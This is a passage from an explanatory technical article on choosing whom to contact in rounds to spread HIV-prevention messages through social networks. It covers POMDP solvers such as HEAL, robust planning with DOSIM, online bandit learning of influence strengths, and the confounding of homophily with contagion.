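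Without adaptive submodularity, a staged problem may have no useful guarantee. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunts", in which the early observations encode where the reward is, and show that under a standard assumption about computing, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. For influence maximisation under myopic feedback, however, Peng and Chen proved that adaptive greedy selection always achieves at least a quarter of 63%, or about 16%, of the best adaptive spread. They also proved that no guarantee above 60.6% is possible for this method. D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci raised the 16% guarantee to 39% in 2021.

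But greedy selection may not make good use of the feedback. Peng and Chen compared worst cases and found that choosing all the seeds greedily in advance was no worse than choosing them greedily one at a time. D'Angelo and colleagues cite a stronger result that on some networks, choosing greedily one at a time reaches only about 63% as many people as choosing greedily in advance. A planner that looks several rounds ahead can account for the value of what a seed would reveal, which is one reason to treat the problem as a POMDP.

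### When the first contacts open the way to others

In two-stage adaptive seeding, which Seeman and Singer introduced in 2013, the planner chooses in stages for a different reason. At the start, it can contact only certain people, such as a shop's existing customers. Peng and Chen describe the first stage as serving only to make those people's friends available as seeds for the second.

The planner therefore has to divide its budget between gaining access and using it. Suppose it can make three contacts. One customer has a single friend, who would reach 15 people, and another has two friends, who would reach 10 different people each. The first customer's friend is the best single seed, but the second customer is the better first contact, because the planner can then seed both friends and reach 20 people. Contacting both customers would leave only one seed, enough to reach 15. The 2015 Facebook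 study of users who followed a topic applied this idea.

### What waiting costs

None of the gaps above account for any loss from waiting. Peng and Chen note that adapting may be slow in practice. A campaign that places one seed a week, for example, would take nearly two years to place 100.

The planner may get most of the benefit much sooner. In the example with 1,000 people and 100 seeds, the planner could place the seeds in equal batches and check the results only between batches.

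| Rounds | Seeds per round | People reached, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | About 650 |
| 2 | 50 | About 760 |
| 5 | 20 | About 870 |
| 10 | 10 | About 930 |
| 100 | 1 | About 960 |

In a network where each seed's influence travels only one step, ten rounds capture about nine-tenths of the gain from 100 rounds. The planner gets feedback quickly in this case, but has to wait longer for it when cascades are longer. Yuan and Tang, whose work Peng and Chen cite, let the planner choose its next seed after seeing only part of a cascade, which shortens the delay but loses some spread.

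A deadline makes waiting more harmful, because late seeds have less time to spread influence. Suppose two seeds each start a separate chain of six other people, and influence always passes, moving one person along each week. With six weeks left, seeding both at once reaches 14 people, including the seeds. Holding the second seed back for three weeks to watch the first reaches only 11. Delay does even more harm if a rival is spreading a competing message.

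In the model that Yadav and colleagues use, influence spreads for a set number of steps after each session. With five sessions and three steps after each, advice from the first group can spread for 15 steps and advice from the last group for only three. But shelter staff would lose this spreading time even with a fixed list, because they have to hold their sessions in sequence. Revising the list between sessions requires little more than asking the participants about their friends. A company that could contact all its seeds today would have to give up spreading time whenever it waited to see results before choosing more seeds.

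## How does a POMDP planner pick whom to contact?

Yadav and colleagues called the shelters' problem Dynamic Influence Maximisation under Uncertainty, or DIME. The planner starts with a network in which some ties are certain and others exist with probability u. In each of T rounds, it chooses K seeds and observes which of their uncertain ties exist. Influence then spreads for L steps before the next round. The planner never observes whom the message has reached, apart from the seeds. The goal is to maximise the average number of people influenced by the end of the last round.

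The solution is an adaptive policy, which selects the next K people to contact based on whatever the planner has done and learned so far.

Influence spreads as in an independent cascade, except that someone who fails to influence a friend tries again at every later step. With p = 0.1, the chance of influencing a friend is 10% after one step, 27% after three (1 − 0.9³) and 79% after fifteen. Yadav and colleagues chose this version because earlier studies had found that it matched real spreading better. Repeated attempts make early seeds more valuable, because they have more chances to influence their friends.

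### The parts of the model

The table shows how Yadav and colleagues expressed DIME as a POMDP.

| Part of the POMDP | What it is in DIME |
|---|---|
| State | Who is influenced, and which of the uncertain ties exist |
| Action | A group of K people to contact |
| Observation | A yes or no for each uncertain tie leading out from those K people |
| Reward | The number of people newly influenced in the round |
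| Initial belief | Nobody is influenced, and each uncertain tie exists with its own probability u, independently of the others |
| Generative model | A simulator that takes a state and a group, and returns a new state, the answers about ties and the reward |

The rewards from all the rounds add up to the total number of people influenced. A table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state would be far too large to store, so the planner uses a simulator instead. For each attempt to pass on the message, the simulator picks success or failure at random and records the result.

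Each person is either influenced or not, and each uncertain tie either exists or doesn't, so a network with N people and M uncertain ties has 2^(N+M) possible states. Yadav puts the shelters' problem at about 2³⁰⁰ states, a 91-digit number. In each round, the planner has about 14 billion groups of six to choose from. Computing the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of rounds is PSPACE-complete in general, and researchers believe this is harder than choosing seeds once, which is NP-hard.

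### How the planner updates its beliefs

The belief state is the planner's probability for each possible state. If b(s) is the probability of state s before a round, the probability of state s′ after choosing group a and hearing answers o is proportional to

Ω(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

T is the chance that the world moves from s to s′ when the planner contacts group a, and Ω is the chance of hearing those answers if s′ is the true state. The model assumes that participants answer correctly, so Ω is 1 for states that fit the answers and 0 for the rest. The planner therefore discards every state that contradicts the answers, models how influence spreads in those that remain, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

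Suppose the planner seeds Xavier, who may be a friend of Yusuf (u = 0.6). With p = 0.1 and three steps before the next round, Yusuf has a 16% chance of hearing from Xavier (0.6 × 27%). That chance rises to 27% if Xavier confirms the friendship and falls to zero if he says they aren't friends. The chances for Yusuf's friends change too, because the message might have reached them through him.

As the rounds go on, the planner learns more and more about the ties but still has to infer from them who has heard.

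### A worked example

Suppose a planner chooses among seven people, A to G. It picks one seed in each of two rounds, and influence spreads one step after each pick (K = 1, T = 2, L = 1). Influence always passes along a tie that exists (p = 1). A has a one-way tie to F, B has ties to C and G, and D has a tie to E, all of which are known to exist. A may also have a tie to B, with probability u = 0.5. Even this small problem has 2⁸ = 256 states, though only two are possible at the start.

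The planner values a seed a, given its belief b, by

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) × maxₐ′ Q(b′, a′).

R is the expected reward in this round. The rest of the formula is the highest expected reward the planner could get from later rounds, averaged over the answers it might receive. In the last round, only R remains.

B gives the highest immediate reward, 3, because seeding it reaches B, C and G. Seeding A reaches A, F and, half the time, B, for an average of 2.5, and seeding D reaches only 2. But B has no uncertain ties leading out, so seeding it reveals nothing about the network. The best second seed, either D or A, then adds two people, for a total of 5.

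If the planner starts with A, what it does next depends on the answer:

- **A has a tie to B.** A, F and B have now heard, and B will pass the message to C and G in the next round without any help. The planner seeds D, which also brings in E. The second round adds four people, for a total of 7.
- **A has no tie to B.** Only A and F have heard. The planner seeds B, which brings in C and G. The second round adds three people, for a total of 5.

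The value of starting with A is therefore 2.5 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 3) = 6. Starting with D and then seeding B gives 5. The table compares the best plan with two simpler ones.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then D | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A, then D whatever the answer | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| A, then D if the tie exists and B if not | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

No fixed sequence does better than 5.5. Half of the gain from starting with A comes from timing, because A may start a chain that continues during the second round, and the other half comes from using the answer.

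In this example, the planner only has to look beyond the current round. Ordinary greedy selection would also start with A if it scored each seed by its spread over both rounds, because A would score 3.5 and B would score 3. But a full POMDP solution, unlike greedy selection, can also choose a seed mainly for what it will reveal. This matters in DIME because adaptive submodularity fails there.

### Why the first solvers ran out of memory

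An offline solver works out in advance what to do for every belief it might reach. Yadav tried one called ZMDP, and it ran out of memory on networks of only 10 people. An online solver works out only the next choice, waits for the observation, and then plans again.

The best-known online solver at the time was POMCP (Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning). It grows a tree in which each possible group branches into the answers the planner might hear, each set of answers branches into the next possible groups, and so on. It doesn't try every path. Each simulation draws a state from the current belief, follows the tree to its edge, adds a new point there, and finishes the remaining rounds with random choices. The solver then updates the average result at every point it passed. On the way down, it picks the group with the highest value of

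average result so far + c√(log(N + 1) / n),

where N is the number of visits to that point in the tree, n is the number of times the solver has tried the group there, and c is a constant. The second part is large for groups it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing alternatives to the current favourite.

POMCP handles a huge number of states by storing a sample of them, called particles, instead of the full belief. But it has to keep its search tree in memory, and the number of possible groups makes the tree enormous. With 30 people and two seeds per round, there are 435 possible pairs, which makes about 189,000 sequences of pairs over two rounds and 82 million over three, before counting the possible answers. POMCP ran out of memory on networks of this size.

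Yadav and colleagues then built PSINET, which does without the tree. It uses three shortcuts:

1. It replaces the simulation of a cascade with an estimate of each person's chance of hearing. The estimate counts the routes from people who have heard and gives longer routes less weight. It ignores any route that passes through more than one person who hasn't heard.
2. It draws a number of complete networks, usually 20, by keeping or deleting each uncertain tie at random. It looks for the best group in each network separately, and the networks then vote.
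3. It adapts a method called QMDP, which scores a choice as if the planner would see the true state from the next round onwards.

The third shortcut removes one of the main reasons to use a POMDP, which is to choose seeds for the information they provide. That information has no value in a plan that assumes all uncertainty will be gone by the next round.

In simulations on both artificial networks and two real networks of homeless youth, PSINET still reached about 60% more people than choosing hubs did, not counting the seeds. But it treated every possible group as a separate option and had to keep a score for each one it tried. Among 150 people there are 11,175 pairs, about 551,000 groups of three and about 20 million groups of four. On the real networks, PSINET couldn't handle more than two seeds per round, too few for shelters that train three or four youths at a time.

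### How HEAL breaks the problem up

Yadav and colleagues designed their next solver, HEAL, to handle larger groups. It forms part of HEALER, a complete system that also collects the friendship data and takes reports back from shelter staff. In each round, HEAL works as follows:

1. **Divide the network.** Before the first round, a standard program splits the network into K parts of similar size, with as few ties between them as possible. Each part will supply one seed per round.
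2. **Sample the uncertain ties.** Within each part, HEAL draws many versions of the network, keeping each uncertain tie with probability u. Every version is a smaller problem with no uncertain ties left.
3. **Try out seeds.** HEAL runs 1,024 simulations on each version, using the same rule as POMCP to decide which seeds deserve more attempts. A simulation contacts one candidate, fills the remaining rounds with random choices and counts the people influenced.
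4. **Average the results.** HEAL combines each candidate's scores from all the versions and picks the one with the highest expected total.
5. **Update the network.** Staff hold the session and ask the participants about their friends. HEAL makes the confirmed ties certain, deletes the others, and repeats the process from step 2.

A variant called HEAL-T divides the network into T parts and takes all K of a round's seeds from one part, so it needs a search tree with K levels. The first level has a branch for each person, and each later level has a branch for each person not yet chosen. Each point in the tree stores the average result of all the groups tried that contain the people chosen so far. If A and B do well in several groups, the search will try more groups with both of them. With 150 people and K = 4, the solver chooses among at most 150 people at each level instead of among 20 million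 groups. The tree still grows exponentially with K, and HEAL-T failed with more than three seeds per round. In the main version, each part supplies only one seed, so the tree has a single level.

### What each shortcut gives up

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that HEAL gives up any guarantee on its results in exchange for speed. HEAL divides the network into parts and must take one seed from each, even if one part contains two large circles of friends and another contains hardly any friendships. It also plans each part separately, so it can't account for messages that cross between parts and might choose someone who has already heard from a friend in another part.

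As Yadav and colleagues describe it, HEAL's averaging counts the probability of each version of the network twice. More probable versions already turn up more often in the sample, and HEAL then weights each version by its probability. A plain average would be correct. With u = 0.6, each extra tie in a version multiplies its weight by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a version with ten more ties than another gets about 58 times the weight. A few versions with unusually many ties could therefore determine the choice.

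Filling the later rounds at random makes all the totals too low, but it may still rank the seeds correctly. In the seven-person example, if the second seed is equally likely to be any of the seven people, starting with A reaches 4.3 people on average and starting with B reaches 3.9. HEAL would choose A, use the answer to plan again, and achieve the best possible average of 6.

HEAL would do less well when the best seed is the one that reveals the most. In the earlier four-seed example, starting with b, whose ties were uncertain, reached about 88 people on average, while starting with a, who had a certain tie to b, reached 73.5. In every version of the network that HEAL draws, a reaches everyone b reaches, plus a. None of those versions has an uncertain tie, so asking b about friends has no value in the simulations. If influence had time to spread fully between rounds, HEAL would therefore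 start with a, as greedy selection does.

HEAL therefore adapts to what it learns, but it doesn't choose people for the information that contacting them would provide. The POMDP accounts for the value of information correctly, but the solver that made the problem manageable ignores most of it. It is unclear how much worse this makes HEAL's choices in real friendship networks, because nobody can compute the best policy for a network of that size to compare them with.

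### What the simulations found

Yadav and colleagues compared HEAL with PSINET on four real networks of homeless youth in Los Angeles. Two came from interviews and each had about 150 to 170 people and 400 to 450 ties. The other two came from Facebook, with 34 people, and MySpace, with 107. The planners chose two seeds in each of five rounds, with p = 0.1 and u = 0.6 on every tie.

HEAL ran about 100 times faster than PSINET. On the two interview networks, it also reached about 70% more people other than the seeds (indirect influence). Indirect influence differed little on the two online networks, where HEAL reached almost everyone. With six seeds per round, HEAL ran in about 40 seconds or less on either interview network.

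The comparison with greedy selection is a better test of whether the POMDP is worthwhile. With four seeds in each of ten rounds, HEAL achieved about 110% more indirect influence than greedy selection, but the lead is smaller if the seeds are counted. In a related test with the same number of seeds, HEAL reached about 100 people besides its 40 seeds, even though random groups replaced two of its ten choices. If that is 110% more than greedy selection would reach, greedy selection would reach about 48 (100 / 2.1). Including the seeds, the totals would be 140 and 88, a lead of about 60%.

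The greedy method was also at a disadvantage because Yadav and colleagues gave it a simplified network, in which each uncertain tie became a certain one with propagation probability u × p. This is exact for a single attempt to pass on the message, but here people keep trying. After ten steps, the probability that the message has crossed an uncertain friendship with u = 0.6 and p = 0.1 is 39%, compared with 46% for the simplified tie. The description also doesn't mention the greedy method using the answers about ties that HEAL received after each round. Some of HEAL's lead may therefore come from better information rather than from looking further ahead.

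*Maximizing Awareness about HIV in Social Networks of Homeless Youth with Limited Information* (Yadav, Chan and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, leaves out the comparison with greedy selection on the grounds that greedy selection loses its guarantee in DIME. This is a weak reason, since HEAL has no guarantee either.

The probabilities are assumptions too. Yadav cites the same 1997 trial of HIV prevention among gay men as the source for p = 0.1 and u = 0.6 in the HEAL simulations and for p = u = 0.5 in the PSINET ones. The simulations show that HEAL is the better solver for the model, but they don't test whether the model fits the shelters. Shelters later used HEALER with real participants, which is a separate test.

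### Planning for refusals and no-shows

DIME assumes that everyone the planner chooses will attend. Staff using HEALER can replace someone who refuses, and the system uses that change when it plans the next round. But it doesn't account for the chance that someone will refuse when it recommends whom to invite. In a trial that Yadav and colleagues ran for *Please be an Influencer?*, 14 of 18 invitations failed because the youth was absent or declined.

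Shelters could invite twice as many people as they need and stop once enough have accepted. This can backfire because the best large group may not contain the best small one. Suppose there is one training place, influence travels one step, and p = 0.5. The shelter is choosing between three people:

- Paula has six friends and would influence 3 on average.
- Quinn has five friends, all of whom are also Paula's friends, and would influence 2.5.
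- Rosa has three friends of her own and would influence 1.5.

The best pair is Paula and Rosa, who together would influence 4.5 people on average, compared with 4.25 for Paula and Quinn. But a shelter that invites Paula and Rosa and stops at the first acceptance may end up with Rosa alone. If Paula is away, the shelter should turn to Quinn, who isn't in the pair. In simulations with artificial networks, choosing twice as many people as needed and taking the first to accept did worse than ordinary greedy selection.

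Yadav and colleagues modelled the invitations themselves as a POMDP and built a solver for it called CAIMS. The planner has several days to fill K places and can take a few actions each day. It can check whether certain people are at the shelter, invite people, or stop for the day. Someone who accepts keeps the place, because the researchers considered it unethical to withdraw an invitation. The state records who is present that day, who has accepted, the day, and the number of actions taken. The only reward comes at the end and equals the expected spread from those who accepted.

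Asking first is useful because an acceptance is final. If the shelter invites Paula and Rosa together while Paula is away, Rosa may take the only place. If it asks about Paula first and learns she is away, it can invite Quinn or wait for Paula to return.

The answers also give information about other people, since homeless youth often come to shelters with their friends. Suppose two friends are each present on half of all days, and on 80% of days they are either both present or both absent. Seeing one of them raises the chance that the other is there from 50% to 80%. CAIMS stores these links in a Markov network, a model of which people tend to be present together. It updates the probabilities exactly, because there are too many possible combinations for a sample of particles to be accurate enough.

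To keep the number of possible groups manageable, CAIMS divides the network into communities and adds up the value of the people chosen in each. This is accurate if few friendships cross between communities. Yadav and colleagues prove a limit on the average error for one step of spread:

q × n² × (1 − 1/ℓ) × p,

where n is the number of people, ℓ the number of communities, q the chance of a tie between members of different communities, and p the largest propagation probability. They describe the error as minimal, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. With 100 people, five communities, q = 10% (as in their simulations) and p = 0.5, it allows an error of 400 people, four times the size of the network.

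In the simulations, CAIMS had six days and three actions per day to fill two places. It reached about 73% and 58% more people than greedy selection on two kinds of artificial network, but only about 25% more on the real networks of homeless youth. The greedy method had to choose its two people in advance, so these figures mostly measure the value of being able to find replacements. CAIMS handles uncertainty about who will come, but unlike HEAL, it assumes the friendship network is known.

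### Planners that learn from practice networks

All of these solvers start from scratch on every new network. Later researchers trained planners in advance with reinforcement learning, so most of the computing is done before a shelter needs an answer. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2021) did this for uncertain attendance in *Contingency-Aware Influence Maximization*. They note that the POMDP approach works only for very few seeds and that the field had since moved to a greedy method called CHANGE. But CHANGE took 10 hours on one processor core to choose 20 seeds among 1,000 people, and few shelters have access to powerful computers.

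The RL4IM planner learns a scoring rule from practice networks. It chooses the people for each round one at a time and receives attendance data only when the round ends. Until then, it counts each invited person as a fraction q of a seed, where q is the chance of attending.

The reward in training needs a similar adjustment, because the value of one more invitation depends on which of the others come. With b − 1 people already invited in the round, there are 2^(b−1) possible combinations. Chen and colleagues use only the two extremes:

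reward = (1 − q) × (gain if none of the others come) + q × (gain if all of them come).

If a person would add 10 people in the first case and 4 in the second, and q is 0.6, the reward is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. Calculating the reward takes four estimates of spread, however many people the planner has invited. The approximation can be poor when q is close to 0 or 1, but the planner still worked well in tests with q at 0.2 and 0.8.

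After training on 200 artificial networks, RL4IM matched or slightly beat CHANGE on new ones, and both reached about twice as many people as random selection. RL4IM picked whom to contact within seconds on an ordinary laptop. However, the same program generated the training and test networks, so the results don't show how well RL4IM would work on a real group of friends with a different structure. RL4IM also assumes that all the ties are known. Its speed advantage may matter less now, because newer fast greedy methods can handle much larger networks.

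*Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes another system, which keeps the partial observability of a POMDP and lets the ties change over time. The paper applies it both to spreading influence and to choosing whom to test during an epidemic.

More recent work examines how to divide the budget between rounds. DIME fixes the number of seeds per round, which suits a shelter whose sessions have a fixed number of places. A company might prefer to contact a few people, see how far the message spreads, and save most of its budget for people the message hasn't reached. In *Sequential Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train two connected planners. One decides how many seeds to use in the current round, possibly none, and the other chooses them.

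Each planner's best choice depends on what the other does, so training both at once can be unstable. For the first half of training, Feng and colleagues split the budget evenly between rounds while the second planner learns to choose seeds. The first planner starts setting the budget in the second half. They report better results than traditional methods, including on networks larger than those used in training. But their system has access to the whole network and to the status of everyone who has been influenced, which is much more information than a shelter would have.

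*Fairness-Aware Profit Maximization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes selecting seeds in rounds. People have different costs, and the planner picks one affordable person at a time to maximise total profit. Its state contains the full network, the communities and the seeds chosen so far, but not how anyone responded, so the planner can't adapt later choices to those responses. All the rounds could be computed before the first contact.

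## How can a planner cope when the strength of influence is unknown?

The propagation probability p is the weakest input to these models. A planner can find out whether a tie exists by asking the people concerned, but nobody can say how likely one friend is to persuade another to take an HIV test. Yadav, Wilder and colleagues report in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization* that HEALER used specific values that shelter staff suggested.

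Even the researchers' own values are inconsistent. The HEAL paper used p = 0.1 and u = 0.6. *Robust, dynamic influence maximization*, by Wilder, Yadav and colleagues, compares HEAL with a new planner using p = 0.6 and u = 0.1, but cites the HEAL paper as the source of these values. The swap leaves the chance of crossing an uncertain tie in one attempt at 0.06, but raises the chance for a certain tie from 0.1 to 0.6.

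A planner can choose seeds that do reasonably well across the range of plausible influence strengths, which is called robust planning. It can also run repeated campaigns and learn the strengths from the results.

### Why an average value is not enough

A planner can put a probability distribution on each tie's p and plan for the average outcome. He and Kempe (2016) point out in *Robust Influence Maximization* that if the errors on different ties are independent, this gives the same plan as simply using each tie's average p. In a single cascade, a tie whose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 behaves exactly like a tie with p = 0.5.

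Errors in p matter when all the ties share them. Suppose a message has to cross two ties in a row, and each tie's p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two values are independent, the message gets through 25% of the time. If both ties have the same p, the chance is the average of 1% and 81%, or 41%. Uncertainty about how HIV advice spreads is mostly shared across ties, because nobody knows how persuasive friends are in general.

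Small errors in estimating p can also have large effects. Suppose a planner has one seed and there are two separate groups of 500 people, where everyone can influence everyone else in their own group. On average, the message reaches about two people if p is 0.1% and about 170 if p is 0.3%. A planner who knows only that p lies between these values may seed the group with the lower p and reach about 1% as many people as it would have in the other.

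### Measuring the worst case

He and Kempe, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) in a separate paper with the same title, score a seed set S by its worst-case ratio:

ρ(S) = min over θ of σ_θ(S) / σ_θ(S*_θ).

Here θ is one possible set of propagation probabilities, σ_θ(S) is the spread of S under θ, and S*_θ is the set of the same size with the largest spread under θ. A ratio of 0.7 means that, whichever possible θ is correct, S achieves at least 70% of the spread the planner could have achieved by knowing θ.

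The ratio is more useful than the worst-case spread. Spread never falls when p rises, so the worst case is always the lowest p on every tie, and a planner who maximised the worst-case spread would ignore all other possible values of p.

Chen and colleagues give each tie an interval of possible values. Their method runs greedy selection twice, once with every p at its lowest and once with every p at its highest, and keeps whichever set reaches more people at the low values. The planner can then calculate a lower bound on the worst-case ratio. If the chosen set reaches 40 people at the low values and greedy selection reaches 80 at the high ones, the ratio is at least 63% of 40/80, or about 32%.

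On real data the ratio was poor. Chen and colleagues took influence probabilities from a film-rating site, where earlier researchers had about 318 observations per tie, which left intervals nearly 0.3 wide. On two networks from the site, for some values within the intervals, the chosen seeds would reach only about 12% and 20% of what greedy selection would reach if it knew those values. On one of the networks, their best sampling method needed about 33,000 observations per tie to raise the calculated low-to-high ratio to 0.8.

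He and Kempe's results look much better. They allow any list of scenarios, such as different topics or even different spreading models. Their algorithm sets a target ratio and caps each scenario's score at that ratio, so that a surplus in one scenario can't make up for a shortfall in another. It adds seeds greedily until every scenario meets the target, then tries a higher or lower target. The proof requires about six times the normal number of seeds for five scenarios and an error margin of 0.1. But on networks built from Twitter topics and from links between news sites and blogs, 50% more seeds were enough to match greedy selection given the true scenario. Two simpler methods did about as well.

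The two sets of results differ partly because they test different kinds of uncertainty. He and Kempe's scenarios in those tests had different ties but the same p, so they don't show how much worse a planner would do without knowing p. Chen and colleagues let every tie vary separately, so in the worst case influence is weak around the chosen seeds and strong everywhere else. Real errors are unlikely to follow that pattern so closely.

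### DOSIM's game against nature

DOSIM, a planner by Wilder and colleagues, groups ties by strength. Shelter staff label each tie as strong or weak, and the planner assumes that all ties of one type share an average probability of influence, p, which is unknown but lies within an interval. The worst case then depends on only a few unknown numbers, instead of one for every tie.

DOSIM treats the problem as a zero-sum game in which the planner picks seeds, an imaginary opponent called nature picks the values of p, and the planner's payoff is the ratio defined above. The planner may use a mixed strategy, choosing at random among seed sets with fixed probabilities.

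Suppose a planner can seed one person and influence travels only one step. Xenia has six close friends, and Yann has 14 acquaintances. The planner knows that close friends listen half the time, but not whether acquaintances listen half the time or never.

| Choice | Acquaintances never listen | Acquaintances listen half the time | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 4 of a possible 4 (100%) | 4 of a possible 8 (50%) | 50% |
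| Yann | 1 of a possible 4 (25%) | 8 of a possible 8 (100%) | 25% |
| Xenia with probability 60%, Yann with 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The mixed choice guarantees an average of 70% over the random draw, more than either person alone guarantees. This guarantee also holds for every value between the two in the table. But a shelter that runs one campaign may draw Yann when acquaintances never listen, and get 25%. If the planner dislikes this risk, Wilder and colleagues suggest changing the payoffs to penalise bad outcomes. They also report that DOSIM mixed only a few seed sets in practice, all with similar worst cases. A planner with two seeds could choose both people.

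A real network has far too many seed sets for a full table, so DOSIM builds the table as it goes, using a method called double oracle:

1. Start with one seed set for the planner and one setting of p for nature.
2. Calculate the best mix for each side, using only the options listed so far.
3. Use greedy selection to find the planner's best reply to nature's current mix.
4. Search a grid of possible settings for the one that most reduces the payoff of the planner's current mix.
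5. Add any new replies to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither side has a new reply.

In the example, the planner's list might start with Xenia, and nature's with acquaintances who listen half the time. The planner's best reply is Yann. Once the planner switches to Yann, nature's best reply is acquaintances who never listen. Once each list has both options, the planner's best mix is 60% Xenia and 40% Yann. Neither side can improve on this, so the loop ends.

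Greedy selection finds a reply worth at least 63% of the best one, because a weighted average of submodular functions is also submodular. Wilder and colleagues prove that DOSIM therefore guarantees at least 63% of the best worst-case ratio that any mix could achieve, minus a small error from the grid. But the grid in the proof is too fine to check fully in practice. With 150 people, 400 ties, five rounds, two types of tie and an error of 0.1, it has about 36 trillion points.

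For campaigns in several rounds, each option on the planner's list is a whole adaptive policy. DOSIM assumes that the strength of individual ties varies around the average for their type, and it learns about them between rounds. For example, if a participant often sees a friend, DOSIM places the strength of that tie in the upper half of the range. To account for no-shows, it adds an extra node for each person, connected only to that person by a tie whose p is the chance that they attend.

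DOSIM chooses each round's seeds greedily, without planning for later rounds, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies. Even so, when both planners were given the parameters, DOSIM reached between 3% fewer and 25% more people than HEAL. This adds to the doubt about how much of HEAL's lead over greedy selection came from planning ahead, although the two tests used different values of p and u.

Wilder and colleagues then tested DOSIM on two networks of homeless youth with wide intervals: 0.2 to 0.8 for strong ties, 0 to 0.4 for weak ties and 0.2 to 0.8 for attendance. In the worst case, DOSIM achieved about 90% of what the greedy method achieved with known parameters. A version that assumed fixed values and full attendance achieved about 72%, and assuming 50% attendance instead closed roughly half the gap. Shelters later used DOSIM with real participants. Someone still has to choose the intervals,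 and the guarantee doesn't cover values outside them.

### Learning from one campaign to the next

A planner who runs many campaigns on the same network can learn p from the results. Researchers call this online influence maximisation and treat it as a combinatorial bandit, a problem of repeatedly choosing between combinations of options with unknown payoffs. Each seed set is a combination, and what the planner learns about a tie from one set helps in evaluating every other set that can spread influence through that tie.

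The planner has to balance using the seeds that look best against trying others it knows less about. A common rule is to assume that influence is as strong as the data plausibly allow. The campaign does well if this assumption is right, and otherwise produces the data to correct it.

Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret:

R(T) = T × α × σ(S*) − (the total spread of the T campaigns),

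where S* is the best seed set and α is the fraction that the selection method guarantees when p is known, such as 63%. If the best seeds would reach 100 people, the yardstick is 63 people per campaign. Everyone is uninfluenced again at the start of each campaign, unlike in the shelters' sessions, which are all part of one campaign.

How fast the planner learns depends on what it sees. With edge-level feedback, it sees which attempts succeeded, as under full-adoption feedback, and can count them. With node-level feedback, it sees only who became influenced and when. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Online Influence Maximization under the Independent Cascade Model with Node-Level Feedback*, consider node-level feedback more realistic, because a platform can see when someone buys a product but rarely whose recommendation led to it.

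The planner can still estimate each friend's influence separately if different combinations of friends adopt. Suppose Carla adopts 20% of the time when only Ahmed has adopted, and 44% of the time when Ahmed and Bea have both just adopted. In the second case, both attempts to influence her fail 56% of the time. Since Ahmed's attempt fails 80% of the time, Bea's must fail 70% of the time (0.56 / 0.8), so her p is 30%. Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole networks by finding the probabilities that best fit all the observed cascades.

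They prove that regret over T campaigns grows at most in proportion to √T, so the bound on the average loss per campaign halves when the number of campaigns quadruples. But the bound also grows with the number of people in the network, n. It is roughly n³√T for edge-level feedback and n^3.5√T or more for node-level feedback. No planner can lose more than n people per campaign, so the edge-level bound is informative only after about n⁴ campaigns. For 150 people, that is about 500 million campaigns, and the node-level bound requires about 76 billion or more. These are worst-case bounds, and real planners can learn much sooner. The node-level method also relies on a step that searches for seeds and plausible probabilities together, which Zhang and colleagues say is hard to implement.

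Some methods reduce how much the planner must learn. *Online Influence Maximization under Independent Cascade Model with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Wen, Kveton and Valko, 2016) describes ties by shared features, so the planner can use results on one tie to estimate the strength of similar ones. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes a method that looks for the single most influential person without knowing the network. The method learns quickest when a few people are far more influential than the rest, but it covers only direct influence. *Budgeted Online Influence Maximization* (2026) allows seeds to have different costs and proves that regret under edge-level feedback grows only with the logarithm of the number of campaigns.

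Maximising spread and learning p can also conflict. Faruk, Shahverdikondori and Zheleva (2025), in *Learning Peer Influence Probabilities with Linear Contextual Bandits*, study a platform that decides which users see which friends' posts. If it always picks the ties that seem strongest, it learns little about the others. They prove that no method can achieve the best possible rate for both goals, and their own method has a setting that controls the balance between them. Accurate estimates for weak ties are worth some lost spread if the platform wants to simulate new campaigns later.

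### Why records help an AI system more than a shelter

Robust planning suits a shelter better than learning does, because a shelter has few chances to observe how influence spreads. The shelters in the pilot studies ran only three sessions and surveyed the youths a month after the last one. Even if staff could watch a particular tie and saw the message fail to cross it all three times, p on that tie could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence).

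An AI system that sends messages on a platform may have records of thousands of earlier campaigns. The method in *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* uses such records to make a cautious estimate for each tie, because no later campaign will correct a mistake. From each tie's observed success rate, it subtracts

√(ln(4mn/δ) / 2N),

where m is the number of ties, n the number of recorded campaigns, N the number of times the tie was tried, and δ the accepted chance of error. With 400 ties, 1,000 campaigns and δ = 5%, a tie that worked twice in two attempts gets an estimate of zero. One that worked 60 times in 100 gets about 31%.

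The records must include the ties that the best seed set would use, even if they don't include that seed set itself. They also have to be relevant to the planned campaign. He and Kempe note that a person's influence can vary a lot by topic, so records of campaigns about films may be little help in predicting who can persuade friends to take an HIV test.

### When similarity looks like influence

More records don't help if the planner mistakes similarity for influence. Friends tend to resemble each other, which is called homophily, so they may do the same things without influencing each other.

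Suppose half of a population are keen runners, and that 80% of the runners and 10% of everyone else will install a running app. Each person is friends only with people of the same kind, and nobody influences anybody. Someone whose friend has installed the app will install it 72% of the time, compared with 23% for someone whose friend hasn't. A planner who doesn't know who the runners are would conclude that influence is very strong.

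*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that this problem is general. Friends tend to have similar hidden traits, so a person's past behaviour is evidence of their friends' traits, which affect what the friends do next. Without strong assumptions, no analysis of observed behaviour can separate the effect of this similarity from influence. Allowing for each person's own past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because it reveals their traits only partly. To solve it, the planner has to measure either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that lead people to become friends.

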